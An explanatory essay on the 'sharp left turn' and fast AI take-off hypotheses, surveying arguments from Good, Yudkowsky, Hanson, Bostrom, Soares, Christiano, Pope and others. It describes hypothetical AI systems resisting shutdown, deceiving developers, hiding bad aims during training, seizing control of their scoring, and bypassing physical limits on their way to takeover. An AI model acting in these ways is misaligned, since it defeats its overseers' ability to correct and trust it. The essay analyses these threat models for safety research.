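# The "sharp left turn", fast AI take-off, and the objection from physical limits

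## The two claims and the steps between them and a catastrophe

The "sharp left turn" and "fast take-off" are two hypotheses about how advanced artificial intelligence (AI) might develop. In a sharp left turn, an AI system's abilities spread to many new fields, but the good behaviour its developers had seen until then does not. *Sharp Left Turn*, a reference entry on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers, defines the term similarly, and the researcher Nate Soares made a well-known case for the hypothesis in 2022. In a fast take-off, AI goes from roughly human-level to far superhuman in days to months, too quickly for society to learn from its mistakes. People who fear a catastrophe from AI often believe in both, and the two are easily confused.

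Developers train a modern AI model by running a program that repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs on a large stock of examples and practice tasks score well. A model generalises when it performs or behaves in new situations as it did in training, without further training for them. Alignment means pursuing the aims the developers intend and accepting their correction. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. The sharp left turn is the claim that capabilities generalise further than alignment does. It does not specify when this would happen or how fast.

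Either hypothesis could be true without the other. For example, alignment could fail to generalise without any take-off. Suppose a company trains a model that writes software well and reports its own mistakes. The next version is also competent at law, chemistry and finance, but it hides its mistakes in those fields because the honesty it learned in programming didn't carry over. For the next ten years the model stays at about the level of a good professional, new drugs still need years of trials, and the economy grows at 3 per cent a year.

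Suppose an AI does exactly what its developers ask and packs decades of research on weapons and medicine into a single year. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper from the research organisation Forethought, argues that human institutions, which work on a much longer timescale, would have no time for extended deliberation or slow trial and error. It adds that some of the resulting problems would arrive before an aligned superintelligence existed to help with them.

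Separating the two claims matters for anyone who objects that physical limits rule these scenarios out. The years it takes to build a chip factory may limit how fast AI advances, but they have no bearing on whether a model hides its mistakes in finance.

Speed does make a failure of alignment more dangerous, though. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026) gives several reasons in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. Faster AI progress would probably outrun safety research and society's ability to respond. Larger jumps between successive released models would remove the chance to learn from the ill effects of intermediate systems. And if AI systems build their successors, one unaligned system could deliberately corrupt all the later ones.

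### From Good to Bostrom

The idea of machines improving themselves beyond human reach is about as old as the computer. Alan Turing said in 1951 that thinking machines "would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers" (quoted in Muehlhauser 2012, *AI Risk & Opportunity*). The best-known version came from I. J. Good, a mathematician who had been chief statistician in Turing's wartime code-breaking team. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, imagined a machine far better than any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design a better machine, and there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion". In the next sentence Good raised alignment too, writing that the machine would be the last invention people need make only if it were "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control"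 (quoted in Bostrom's later book, reproduced by Bookmate). He thought it more probable than not that someone would build the machine within the twentieth century (organism.earth's collection of Good's quotations).

Researchers now call Good's loop recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, which help to build even better ones. Ord uses the term broadly, including for cases where humans still do almost all the work or where the gains quickly run out. This broad use is helpful because the loop can exist without an explosion. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) disputes Good's "unquestionably" for this reason. Its economic models allow an explosion, but one may not happen if new ideas become harder to find or if some scarce input limits the loop.

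*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects blog posts from late 2008 in which the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued the point at length. ("Foom" is the debate's word for the explosion.) Yudkowsky's case starts from a comparison with bonds. If an owner spends the interest as it comes in, the total received grows linearly, *y* = *m*·*t*. If the owner buys more bonds with each payment, the rate of earning depends on the sum so far, d*y*/d*t* = *m*·*y*, and the sum grows exponentially, *y* = e^(*m*·*t*). Human brains have stayed roughly constant while the knowledge they produce has accumulated, but an AI that rewrites its own methods would feed its output back into the system that produces it.

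Yudkowsky concluded that a closed loop should either level off or grow explosively, since only an oddly exact law of diminishing returns would hold it to a pace that humans can manage. He did not conclude that growth must be fast. A compiler (a program that translates code for a machine to run), for example, can optimise itself only once, gaining perhaps 50 per cent in speed.

Hanson asked why this loop should differ from all the others, since tools have always helped to make better tools. In 1962 Douglas Engelbart proposed a set of computer tools for improving computer tools, and by 1968 his team was demonstrating the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand professionals. The team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed without displacing much. Hanson argued that this happened because tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the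 small ones usually accumulate across a large community. He also calculated that the AI he took Yudkowsky to be proposing, which would go from unimportant to world-dominating in about a week, would have to grow by more than twenty orders of magnitude (factors of ten), or some sixty doublings.

Yudkowsky rejected the figure. He expected that an AI would take some years of work to reach a critical point, and would then improve by two to six orders of magnitude before it had molecular nanotechnology, meaning machines that build things by placing atoms or molecules precisely. He wrote that his argument would still hold if the foom took two years. Two years would give laboratories time to run many experiments and governments time to notice, so an objection that defeats the one-week claim may not defeat the two-year one. He also treated speed and alignment as separate questions. He expected an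 "unFriendly" foom by default, in which the AI's values drift while it changes itself, but he hoped for a foom by an AI whose values stay intact through every change.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the subject much of its present vocabulary in *Superintelligence* (2014). As *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, summarises it, a slow take-off lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Bostrom wrote the pace as a fraction:

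rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Bostrom expresses the rate at which a system's intelligence grows as optimisation power divided by recalcitrance. Optimisation power is the effort going into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard it is to get results from that effort. After a point Bostrom calls crossover, most of the effort comes from the system itself. Suppose that effort then grows in proportion to the system's intelligence. Intelligence grows exponentially if recalcitrance is constant, linearly if recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, and faster than exponentially if recalcitrance falls. The equation is true by definition, so any forecast of growth depends on what is assumed about the two quantities.

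Bostrom expected effort to rise, thought recalcitrance would probably fall, and judged a fast or moderate take-off likely. The reading-group guide expresses doubt, and illustrates how far an ordinary company is from crossover. If Google made its search 10 per cent faster, its staff, who might spend 0.5 per cent of their working time searching, would save 0.05 per cent of their working time, and the next improvement would arrive 1.0005 times as fast. AI companies are closer to crossover because their products already help write the code for new AI systems. Cunningham and colleagues see signs over the past year of a loop in which AI speeds up AI research.

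### Why a "slow" take-off is still quick

In 2018, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed defining take-off by the growth of the world economy. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* quotes his definition, under which take-off is slow if there is "a complete 4 year interval in which world output doubles" before the first one-year interval in which it doubles.

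A take-off that is "slow" by Christiano's definition would still be fast by ordinary standards. An economy that grows at 3 per cent a year doubles in about 23 years, while one that doubles in four years grows at about 19 per cent a year. If world output doubled between 2030 and 2034 and, after a brief pause, doubled again by the end of 2035, Christiano's definition would count that as slow. On Bostrom's scale, a change over a few years is moderate. AI Impacts, a research group, searched estimates of past world output for times when the economy doubled without an earlier doubling that took at most four times as long. It found two apparent cases around the beginnings of agriculture, one between 4000 and 3000 BC and a less certain one between 10,000 and 4000 BC. Records from those millennia are sparse, but a take-off too fast to meet Christiano's definition of slow would have no clear precedent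 in the past five thousand years.

The essay *Davidson on takeoff speeds* compares this kind of progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but so steep that nobody would want to ski down it. The essay is about a report that the researcher Tom Davidson wrote for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Davidson measured take-off as the time from AI that could readily automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to AI that could automate all of them. He predicted that this would take about three years, and that significantly superhuman AI would follow within another year.

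Some researchers think that economic output is the wrong thing to watch. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a discussion of Christiano's essay, Yudkowsky expected growth to stay near 5 per cent a year until the world abruptly ended, with no period of booming output first. Daniel Kokotajlo has also argued that an AI takeover might come before growth accelerates. A set of slides on Davidson's approach, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, avoids some of the confusion by distinguishing capabilities take-off, which is how quickly AI itself improves around human level, from impact take-off, which is how quickly AI's effect on the world increases.

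### Five links

A scenario of sudden catastrophe usually depends on five steps between improvement in an AI system and power over the physical world. Critics see a different kind of limit at each step.

1. Better algorithms. AI systems take over the research that makes AI more efficient. Besides the worry that ideas get harder to find, critics point out that researchers must test ideas on chips. Cunningham and colleagues note that AI companies often put a large part of their computing into experiments, which is some distance from Yudkowsky's picture in 2008. He suspected then that a desktop computer could support a mind of roughly human ability, given a good enough design.

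2. More effective computing. Davidson's framework multiplies the amount of computing by the quality of the algorithms and calls the product effective compute, so that doubling the efficiency of the algorithms is worth as much as doubling the chips. The limits here are energy and chips. Somebody has to manufacture the processors and supply the electricity, and better algorithms do neither.

3. New knowledge. The enlarged supply of machine thinking has to produce discoveries outside AI. The reading-group guide reports an objection from the writer Kevin Kelly, that faster thought would not speed progress up very much because slower processes would become the bottleneck. The arithmetic is simple. If experiments take up a tenth of a project's time and cannot go faster, then even instantaneous thinking makes the whole project only ten times as fast. Yudkowsky's answer is that a well-designed mind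 would need far less data than humans do. Cunningham and colleagues raise a separate doubt, which is that AI might improve narrowly, at the tasks of AI research, without improving much at the broader tasks that matter to the economy.

4. New technology. Someone must turn a discovery into a device or a material that works, and here the limits come from materials and chemistry: what substances can bear, which reactions will run, how precisely anything can place a molecule. Hanson added in 2008 that manufacturers often don't know how they achieve the quality they do. They might like to automate all of it, but they lack the knowledge to do so.

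5. Physical power over the world. A working prototype threatens nobody until it exists in quantity, or in the right place. Critics point to factories, which need machinery, inputs and transport, and to institutions, which grant permits, run trials and can refuse.

Both sides use institutional delay as evidence. Critics take it as a reason to expect gradual change. Yudkowsky, in the discussion with Christiano, used vaccines to argue the opposite. He said that people can already design a vaccine in a day and that bureaucracy takes up the rest of the time, so an AI that designs one in an hour changes almost nothing. He therefore expected moderately capable AI to have little effect on the economy until some system could get around the bureaucracy altogether. If he is right, slow institutions would delay the visible effects of AI without slowing its progress, and the world would get less warning.

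Yudkowsky also proposed a way for an AI to do without factories. When Hanson remarked that an AI would struggle to build its physical equipment undetected if manufacturing was not local, Yudkowsky replied that it might need only a few proteins ordered by mail. Ribosomes, the parts of a cell that assemble proteins, are already fairly general molecular factories, and they can replicate. Hanson answered that this assumes a week-old machine would know enough to turn a few proteins into an industry more powerful than the rest of the world's. Neither persuaded the other, and by then their disagreement had moved from the nature of intelligence to a question of chemistry, namely what a small quantity of protein can be made to do.

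## Nate Soares's 2022 argument that capabilities outrun alignment

Nate Soares set out his argument about the sharp left turn in the June 2022 post *A central AI alignment problem*. Soares works with Yudkowsky at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has worked on alignment since the early 2000s. He sees alignment as a normal scientific problem, of a kind that humanity has solved many times, rather than an extraordinarily hard one. He is pessimistic because almost nobody seems to be working on its central difficulty.

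### A well with a free parameter

Soares expects that some team will eventually build an AI that generalises so far beyond its training that it masters physics, bioengineering and psychology, and can threaten the whole world more or less single-handedly. It could gain its most dangerous abilities without being trained for them, just as humans reached the Moon without having evolved to build rockets. The rest of the argument requires only that the AI's ability spread to many fields, not that the AI be able to do great harm.

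Soares expects ability to spread across tasks because good thinking is an "attractor well", like a hollow that a ball rolls into from many starting points. Many different training tasks teach the same lessons about how to think accurately and usefully. In his comparison with arithmetic, four people empty their bags of apples onto a table and two people share out the pile. A few simple laws determine the result, and the same laws hold for coins or sheep. A learner that sees enough such cases will find the laws and can apply them to things it has never counted. A system doesn't have to reason very well to become formidable. Humans still reason quite badly by any absolute standard, but they are much better than chimpanzees at an enormous range of skills.

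The capabilities well does not determine what the system is trying to achieve. In textbook decision theory, an ideal planner chooses the action *a* that maximises E[*U*(outcome) | *a*], the expected value of the outcome under some scoring rule *U*. Better knowledge of physics or of people improves the planner's forecasts whatever *U* is, so it does not favour one *U* over another. Soares's third premise is that nothing comparable to the capabilities well pulls a system's aims towards those its developers prefer.

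His last premise is that growing ability damages whatever good behaviour training produced. A system can pursue almost any aim better if it keeps running, so a trained habit of accepting shutdown conflicts with its general reasoning about how to achieve its aims. Soares expects this reasoning to override the habit, just as a child who has memorised a wrong sum drops it after learning to add. He concludes that, by default, alignment will fail at about the time capabilities start to generalise very well. "By default" leaves room for a technical solution that would either keep the system aligned through the turn or make it aligned afterwards.

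Soares says that recursive self-improvement could lead to the turn but isn't required. Humans far outstrip other animals without understanding or rewriting their own minds. He means an intelligence "general enough to be dangerous", which humans have and chimpanzees don't. Evidence that AI speeds up AI research only slowly would therefore count against Good's intelligence explosion, but not much against Soares's argument.

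### The laboratory that thought alignment was easy

Soares illustrates the argument with a fictional laboratory, OpenMind, which trains its systems in many video games and simulated environments. The systems learn to pursue objectives the staff describe in plain English. OpenMind trains them to accept shutdown by teaching them to let certain characters remove them from a game, and to keep their side effects small by teaching them not to strip-mine the landscape in Minecraft. It also trains them on moral dilemmas, such as whether to poison the operator's opponent, and they learn to answer these as well as any other question. The staff conclude that they got lucky and alignment is easy.

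Then one system takes the sharp left turn. OpenMind had trained it to accept shutdown and to stop convincing itself that bad situations are unlikely. The lesson about bad situations carries over to new fields, because a planner that underestimates danger plans badly whatever its aims are. The training to accept shutdown doesn't carry over, so the system starts to avoid being switched off and deceives the staff when deception is useful.

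OpenMind's tests couldn't have given anyone warning, because a system that cares about people and one that has merely learned which answers score well would both pass the moral dilemmas. Knowing the right answer is a capability. Soares therefore expects AI systems to do better and better on measures of alignment before the turn, and the results to create a false sense of security.

Soares borrows a much harder test from Yudkowsky, which is to get an AI to put two strawberries on a plate, identical down to their cells, and then do nothing else. Copying the cells takes great ability, making strawberries rather than something else shows that the developers can direct that ability, and stopping afterwards shows that the system stays within limits. No game in OpenMind's collection tests all three together at a dangerous level of ability.

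### Why reality corrects beliefs but not goals

Yudkowsky made a related argument the same month in MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect disaster from advanced AI. When a system has a false belief, "reality hits back at your wrong predictions". The system makes an error, its score falls, and training adjusts it. But if a system has a wrong goal that produces the right behaviour in every training case, training has no error to correct.

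Suppose a company trains a robot to clear broken goods from a warehouse where all the broken items, and no others, have red labels. If the robot underestimates the weight of a crate, it will drop it, and training will fix the mistake. But a robot that aims to clear items with red labels will score as well as one that aims to clear broken items. The company will notice the difference only when the robot works in a warehouse where the goods are labeled differently.

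The obvious remedy, training in more varied warehouses, does help. Developers can often arrange for a wrong goal to lower the score, so the difference between beliefs and goals isn't absolute. Yudkowsky replies that when people supply the score, a sufficiently capable system can get a high one by doing what they want, but also by deceiving them or taking control of the scoring. The score therefore doesn't reliably indicate that an action was good, even if the training warehouses are more varied.

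MIRI's list also includes a stronger claim about shutdown. Yudkowsky writes that a machine can't fetch coffee if it is dead, and the same holds for almost any other goal. MIRI's researchers tried and failed to find a coherent formula for an agent that would let people shut it down without itself trying to bring the shutdown about. Yudkowsky compares training a capable reasoner to accept shutdown with training a system that has grasped arithmetic to say that 222 + 222 = 555. Developers might manage it on the training problems, but he would expect the exception to break on new ones. The failure to find a formula shows that the problem is hard, but not that every system trained to accept shutdown will stop accepting it.

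### Where the new abilities come from

In July 2022 Soares published a follow-up discussing about a dozen research plans, mostly through imagined conversations with their proponents. He warned that he was probably misrepresenting some of them. One conversation reveals an assumption that he had not spelled out in the first post.

Soares imagines the researcher Vivek Hebbar objecting that every adjustment during training carries information about both how to achieve things and what to achieve, so developers with a good enough way of scoring outcomes could keep training until the system was both capable and aligned. Soares answers that this assumes all of the system's gains come from training. He expects many of them to come from elsewhere, just as much of what modern humans can do comes from culture and textbooks rather than their genes. The system would then become more capable without developers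 scoring each step.

The argument seems to depend mainly on where AI systems get their new abilities. If they keep getting them mostly from training that developers control and score, developers have regular chances to correct the systems' aims too. Those chances become rarer if the systems learn mostly from their own thinking, notes and experiments. Soares gives reasons to expect the second case, but he doesn't describe how an AI would learn so much by itself or estimate how much it would learn.

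Soares uses the same assumption to criticize a plan called eliciting latent knowledge, in which developers train a second system to report the first system's knowledge, so that they can correct the first if it shows signs of deception. He argues that if the new abilities didn't come from training, more training may not correct them quickly. The first system's concepts might also suddenly become unreadable to the second. He compares this to scanning animals' brains throughout evolution. Tools that decoded the visual cortex well might become nearly useless when one species began to reason about abstract mathematics.

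Soares rejected the proposal to train AI to tell the truth. He argued that nobody knew how to build a highly capable system that would reliably keep making as much diamond as possible, and that truth is much harder to define than diamond, which is only carbon atoms in a particular lattice. He was more favorable toward interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI models, and a few theoretical projects, which he thought would address the central problem if they succeeded far beyond his expectations.

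### "Instead of arguing for it"

In the first post, Soares says he is "flatly summarizing my point instead of arguing for it", and he concedes that the summary may not convince readers. His co-worker Rob Bensinger helped extract the post from a longer draft, and Soares published it although he wasn't very happy with it.

The post is vague about what would trigger the turn, how sudden it would be, and what warning signs would come first. Soares says only that the turn will come at some point, as systems start to work well far outside their training. His main evidence that it would be sudden is that the trend in the ecosystem's records for measures such as airspeed and cargo capacity bent sharply when humans arrived. He wrote in the follow-up that his model doesn't predict much more advance evidence than people already had in 2022.

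Paul Christiano, who knew MIRI's thinking well, objected to this vagueness in a long reply to the follow-up. He argued that calling something a capabilities well isn't helpful until someone describes what the well looks like and why a particular safety method would fail there. He listed four ways a system might gain abilities outside ordinary training. It might search for good policies internally, some of its internal patterns might come to dominate others, it might reason about how to think better, or it might run new algorithms with risks of their own. He thought some of these posed real problems, but none seemed fatal to his approach. He also pointed out that nobody had arrived at the sharp left turn by studying a series of failed safety methods and finding what the failures had in common, and that existing methods failed for more basic reasons.

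The researcher John Wentworth defended Soares, saying that finding a concrete statement of a problem can be the hardest part of solving it, and that people who insist on concreteness first tend to work on the wrong things. This is a reasonable point about research strategy but a weaker defence of Soares's forecast, because difficulty in describing a mechanism isn't evidence that the mechanism exists.

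Soares raised the charge of unfalsifiability himself, in a footnote. He denied that he would ignore evidence. He was naming in advance some results that he wouldn't count against his view, such as a language model answering moral questions as well as other questions. He admitted that sceptics are liable to remain sceptical until it is too late, and called this property of his model inconvenient. He also listed three things that could change his mind:

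- A technical understanding of intelligence could undermine the model.
- AI systems might pass certain thresholds of ability without any turn, though he could not specify the thresholds and only hoped to know them when he saw them.
- Full superintelligence might arrive without a turn, which would settle the matter too late to be useful.

Soares's claim is falsifiable in principle, but he doesn't offer a test that a sceptic could run and that both sides would accept. His reasoning also limits the evidence his supporters can use, because if good behaviour in weak systems is weak evidence of what happens after the turn, then bad behaviour in those systems isn't strong evidence of a turn either.

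### Breaking the model into claims

The Alignment Forum lists a two-part attempt to make the idea more precise, *Refining the Sharp Left Turn threat model*. Victoria Krakovna, Vikrant Varma, Ramana Kumar and Mary Phuong wrote the first part in August 2022, and they divided Soares's picture into three claims:

1. Capabilities generalise to many fields without training specific to those fields.
2. Alignment techniques that worked before the transition fail during it.
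3. Humans can't intervene to prevent the transition or to align the system, either because they don't notice in time or because they notice and can't solve the problem fast enough.

They made two further claims optional: that abilities in different fields all generalise at the same time, and that they do so in an abrupt jump. This improves on the original post, since a reader can now accept that alignment fails while rejecting the jump. It also shows that the speed of AI progress matters to the third claim, since slower progress would give people more time to intervene.

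Krakovna and her co-authors then suggested mechanisms for the first claim. Most involve a system doing useful thinking outside the training process. It might write notes to itself until its accumulated knowledge reaches some critical point. It might find a general method of learning that replaces many specialised tricks. Or it might come across an explanation of step-by-step reasoning that lets it do a week's worth of thinking with the computing power it used to need for a day's worth.

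They proposed that an abrupt jump could happen if many skills improve steadily while one missing skill limits them all. When the system acquires that skill, all the others become more effective at once. Their main example is situational awareness, a system's knowledge that it is an AI and of how its developers train and use it. A system with that knowledge can include itself in its plans.

These suggestions give researchers possible triggers to look for, but not estimates of how likely each mechanism is or how large a jump it would cause. By 2026, AI systems commonly reason step by step before they answer, and often work in teams of agents. Developers introduced both abilities in stages over several years, which is some evidence that these mechanisms don't have to produce a sudden jump.

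The first part left the failure of alignment techniques for later. In the second part, from November 2022, Rohin Shah replaced Phuong as a co-author, and the group examined a plan for surviving a turn. Developers would look for a model with good aims before the turn and rely on the model itself to preserve them. They would train the model to understand its situation only after finding good aims, because a model that became aware of its situation while its aims were still bad could learn to hide them. Whenever developers saw that happening, they would restart the search.

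The authors saw several weaknesses in this plan. Models with good aims may be hard to find among the many that only appear to have them, and a model may be unable to reflect on its aims until the turn has already begun. One reader raised a more basic objection. The reader wrote that the danger is a system keeping its old aims, rather than swapping them for new ones, and doing something terrible in pursuit of them once it has more options. The red-label robot is an example, since its aim never changes. Krakovna agreed that this was a serious challenge, and hoped that a model that really aimed to be helpful would ask people for guidance in unfamiliar situations.

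### A mechanism Soares endorsed

*Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty* (Karnofsky, 2023) gives the most detailed account of why alignment would lag. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, wrote it after a long exchange with Soares, who reviewed the text and broadly endorsed its description of his view.

The two men considered a deliberately gentle way to train a powerful AI. Developers build a language model about a thousand times the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, and train it to predict text. They then train it for about ten more episodes to imitate an alignment researcher called Alice. Nobody rewards the model for ambitious results, and a perfect imitation of a decent person would be safe.

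Soares thinks the method would still go wrong. In his rough account, the model at first improves by learning shallow facts, such as that Alice says her favourite colour is blue, but it eventually runs out of these. To predict what Alice does when she is stuck on a problem nobody has solved, it needs patterns of thought like hers, such as stepping back to ask what the goal is, removing obstacles, and gaining knowledge or resources that will be useful later. Without them, the model works without direction, perhaps repeating an analysis Alice has already done, and produces nothing of value.

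Those patterns are useful for almost any goal, and human writing is full of them. The text contains much less information about why Alice avoids terrible actions. She doesn't murder strangers for their money, but a sensible selfish person wouldn't either, because it is a bad plan. A model could therefore predict her behaviour well without learning what she cares about. When it later does original research, it will notice and correct flaws in its problem-solving because they stop it from making progress, but nothing similar corrects flaws in its reluctance to do harm.

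Soares put about 85 per cent on this view. Karnofsky found the danger plausible but much less likely. He thought an AI might do good research while remaining dumb in many ways and not reflecting much on its own goals, and that a realistic amount of training might be enough to make it avoid egregious actions. When asked why he was so confident, Soares described a game he plays in his head, in which he proposes a way for the AI to go wrong, imagines an opponent's answer, and tries again. He conceded that the game is hard to score because both players are making things up. This is weak support for an estimate of 85 per cent, although his account now gives critics specific steps to dispute.

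Karnofsky said Soares should change his mind if AI systems trained by roughly the methods of 2023 produced really useful alignment research while still being silly in other important ways. Karnofsky himself would move towards Soares's view if AI became the lead author of interesting papers in other sciences and nothing similar happened in alignment. Soares doubted this test would give a clear result, because he considers much of what other people call alignment research hopeless.

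This argument does not require a sudden change. A model could learn Alice's problem-solving gradually over years of training without learning her values. Karnofsky treated the chance of a large, abrupt gap between AI systems and the people supervising them as a separate disagreement with Soares.

A review on the LessWrong page of *A central AI alignment problem* describes how an abrupt version might work. Early in training, a network may be a loose collection of rules of thumb that together pursue roughly the intended goals. A more unified planner would score better, so training pushes the network towards one. But the planner would store its goals differently, and training favours it for its competence, whether or not it has inherited the earlier goals. The reviewer defends Soares's idea as a specific mechanism but admits to not understanding the problem well.

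In *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* (2025), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes proposes a clearer trigger, open-ended progress. He argues that such progress comes from generating ideas, selecting the good ones, and accumulating them so that later ideas build on earlier ones. For example, mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper would come out knowing more mathematics. An AI that could do the same in any field would keep encountering options that its training never covered, and its developers would have had no chance to check its aims against them.

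Byrnes judged in January 2025 that publicly available models lacked this combination to any significant degree, because what they worked out in one session didn't permanently change what they knew. He allowed that this judgement might soon be out of date. His version lets researchers watch for systems that keep learning by themselves from their own judgements. It also differs from Soares's original claim, since this kind of learning could arrive over years.

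### Whether anyone would see it coming

Ethan Perez and Neel Nanda suggested in September 2022 that researchers might be able to predict sharp left turns. They cited seven tasks from BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models. On these tasks, scores stayed low as models grew and then rose sharply at a certain size, but the probability that the models gave to the correct answers rose smoothly throughout.

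Arithmetic can produce this pattern. Suppose a task has ten steps and a model must get every one right. If it gets each step right half the time, it completes the task about once in a thousand attempts. At 80 per cent per step it succeeds about 11 per cent of the time, and at 95 per cent about 60 per cent. Someone who records only completed tasks will see almost no successes and then a sudden jump, although the model's accuracy on each step improved steadily.

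Perez and Nanda proposed tracking dangerous behaviour by measuring whether larger models assign more probability to deceptive or power-seeking answers. After criticism, they clarified that the method might show whether such behaviour will emerge, but not when. One critic pointed out that they had shown smooth curves only for tasks where scores later jumped. If the curves look the same for tasks where scores never jumped, a smooth rise doesn't help much in predicting a jump. Nanda still expected abrupt changes inside models to be important.

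Later work has both strengthened and limited the suggestion. Quanta Magazine (2024) reported that Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo found that apparently sudden abilities, such as adding numbers, look gradual and predictable when researchers give credit for partly correct answers. The computer scientist Tianshi Li replied that their paper doesn't explain how to predict which measures will jump, or when. Wei, in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, adds that for some tasks, such as transcribing words into the phonetic alphabet, even the smoother measure has a large kink that is hard to predict from the earlier trend.

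This research weakens the case for sudden jumps in ability more than the case for a failure of alignment. To forecast a sharp left turn, researchers would also need to measure what a system will aim at in situations it has never met, and the probability it gives to an answer on a test doesn't measure this. A system that understood the test could give reassuring answers for the wrong reasons.

How much warning people get may also depend on how capable AI is when the first turn happens. Adam Jermyn (2022), in *It matters when the first sharp left turn happens*, considers a first turn near human-level ability especially dangerous, because researchers wouldn't have been able to study deception in weaker systems or use powerful AI tools. Jermyn suggests putting weak models in environments that encourage alignment to fail, so that the first failures come early and do little damage. In MIRI's list,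 Yudkowsky accepts that such experiments could teach something but doubts that the fixes would last. A weak model in a toy environment has no real chance of overpowering its developers, so training it not to try would probably produce a local patch, which he expects a superintelligence to break.

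## Human evolution as the one precedent

Soares and Yudkowsky both cite human evolution as evidence for the sharp left turn. Natural selection favours inclusive genetic fitness, which is roughly how well an organism spreads its genes through its own offspring and those of its relatives. After a very long time under this pressure, humans suddenly outperformed all other species, and they used some of their new abilities to avoid having children.

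Soares argues in *A central AI alignment problem* that humans came to understand fitness without coming to want it. Apes ate because they were hungry and had sex because it felt good. They couldn't have done either for the sake of fitness, because they couldn't reason about it. Humans can, but they still invented condoms and would fight anyone who tried to take away their enjoyment of good food. Clever people are often eager to have more accurate beliefs, but hardly any want to replace their love of a good meal with a calculation of how much they must eat to reproduce.

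The analogy maps onto AI training as follows.

| Human history | AI training |
|---|---|
| Natural selection | Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model's internal numbers to improve its score |
| Genetic fitness | The training objective, meaning whatever the score measures |
| Hunger, lust and other drives | The aims a model picks up because they lead to good scores |
| Culture | What an AI learns after training, from its own reasoning, notes and experiments |
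| Contraception | Behaviour that serves the model's aims but not the developers' |

The analogy is meant to support the predictions that AI abilities would jump in a very short time compared with the training that came before, and that aims that led to good behaviour in training would stop doing so once the AI had more options. Soares adds that chimpanzees follow human cues more readily than squirrels do, but he sees no reason to expect a much smarter chimpanzee to be more willing to set aside its hunger for the sake of its genes.

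He expected critics to reply that natural selection isn't an intelligent designer, that humans weren't so far above the trend, or that the invention of culture explains the jump and AI can't repeat it. The reply about culture became the basis of a detailed rebuttal a year later.

### What culture changed

Quintin Pope's *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023) argues that the human jump had a specific cause that AI development lacks. In other species, each generation learns a great deal, but that learning is lost when the generation dies. Only genetic changes accumulate, and they are slight from one generation to the next. Human culture let people pass on part of what they had learned, so their children could build on it, and knowledge began to accumulate at the pace of learning rather than genetic change.

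Pope roughly estimates the difference by assuming that a brain makes two updates a second, a generation lasts 20 years, and only one part in 10,000 of what people learn becomes a lasting part of culture.

2 updates per second × 20 years ≈ 1.2 billion updates per generation

1.2 billion ÷ 10,000 ≈ 100,000

On these assumptions, culture advances about 100,000 times as fast as genetic evolution. The inputs are guesses. The calculation also treats one update in a brain as equal to one generation of genetic change, although Pope thinks the brain's update is probably worth more. But even if the result is a thousand times too high, culture still advances 100 times as fast.

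In this account, the ability of individual brains rose smoothly as brains grew larger, but this made little difference until what individuals learned was no longer lost.

Pope sees no comparable waste of learning in AI. A developer who imitated evolution would train an enormous number of small models for billions of steps, delete them all, make one slight change to the training program and start again. Real developers put most of their computing into one large model. Some researchers have tried nesting one learning process inside another, but Pope finds no sign that a huge imbalance between the two levels is worthwhile. One method used 10 to 40 times as much computing in its inner loop, and later work got about the same performance with almost none of that computing.

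Pope admits that developers train each new model from scratch, which seems to waste earlier learning, as happened with humans before culture. But leading models use far more computing than their predecessors, so there is less to recover than one might think. If each model uses ten times as much as the last, all the earlier ones together used about 11 per cent as much as the newest. Even if ten earlier models had each used as much as the newest, perfect reuse would give only about an elevenfold gain, whereas Pope puts the gain from human culture at around a billionfold. AI developers also already pass learning on, since models learn from human writing and, increasingly, from text that earlier models wrote or edited.

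Pope says that to repeat the human case, a developer would have to build an inner learner whose objective makes no reference to human values, give it about a billion times as much optimisation power as the process that trains it, and let it run without supervision. He compares this to a car company whose cars explode because it uses land mines as hubcaps, and whose safety record therefore holds no lessons for other manufacturers.

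Developers have moved slightly in this direction since 2023. Models now often reason at great length about a problem before training adjusts them. But developers can score the reasoning as well as the answer, and the models start with what they have already learned about people.

Pope's rebuttal depends on his explanation of the human jump, which is less certain than his tone suggests. Other animals also pass on learning: young apes imitate their mothers, and beavers leave dams to the next generation. Perhaps each generation of these animals passes on only about as much as it received, so nothing builds up, but that doesn't explain why human culture started to grow. If humans became able to pass on more by degrees, Pope's account holds up well. If the cause was something more like grammar, which lets a species make much better use of the brains it already has, then a small innovation produced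 a large gain in ability, and nobody can be sure that AI research won't find a similar one.

Pope concludes that if people understand the mechanism behind the human jump, and it doesn't apply to AI, they should not cite evolution in forecasts of AI progress at all, even as an illustration. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, objects in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* that this standard would rule out most arguments from past cases, and that sceptics don't apply it elsewhere. This is a fair objection to excluding evolution entirely, but it doesn't support the prediction of a jump, because anyone who relies on a past case still has to say which of its features AI shares.

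### The fast take-offs that Pope allows

Pope doesn't rule out a fast take-off. AI systems might contribute to AI research, and progress could speed up sharply at about the time they contribute more than humans do. Or they might seek out new training data that give them useful abilities. An AI working on bioengineering, for example, could gather and analyse biological data in a very fast cycle.

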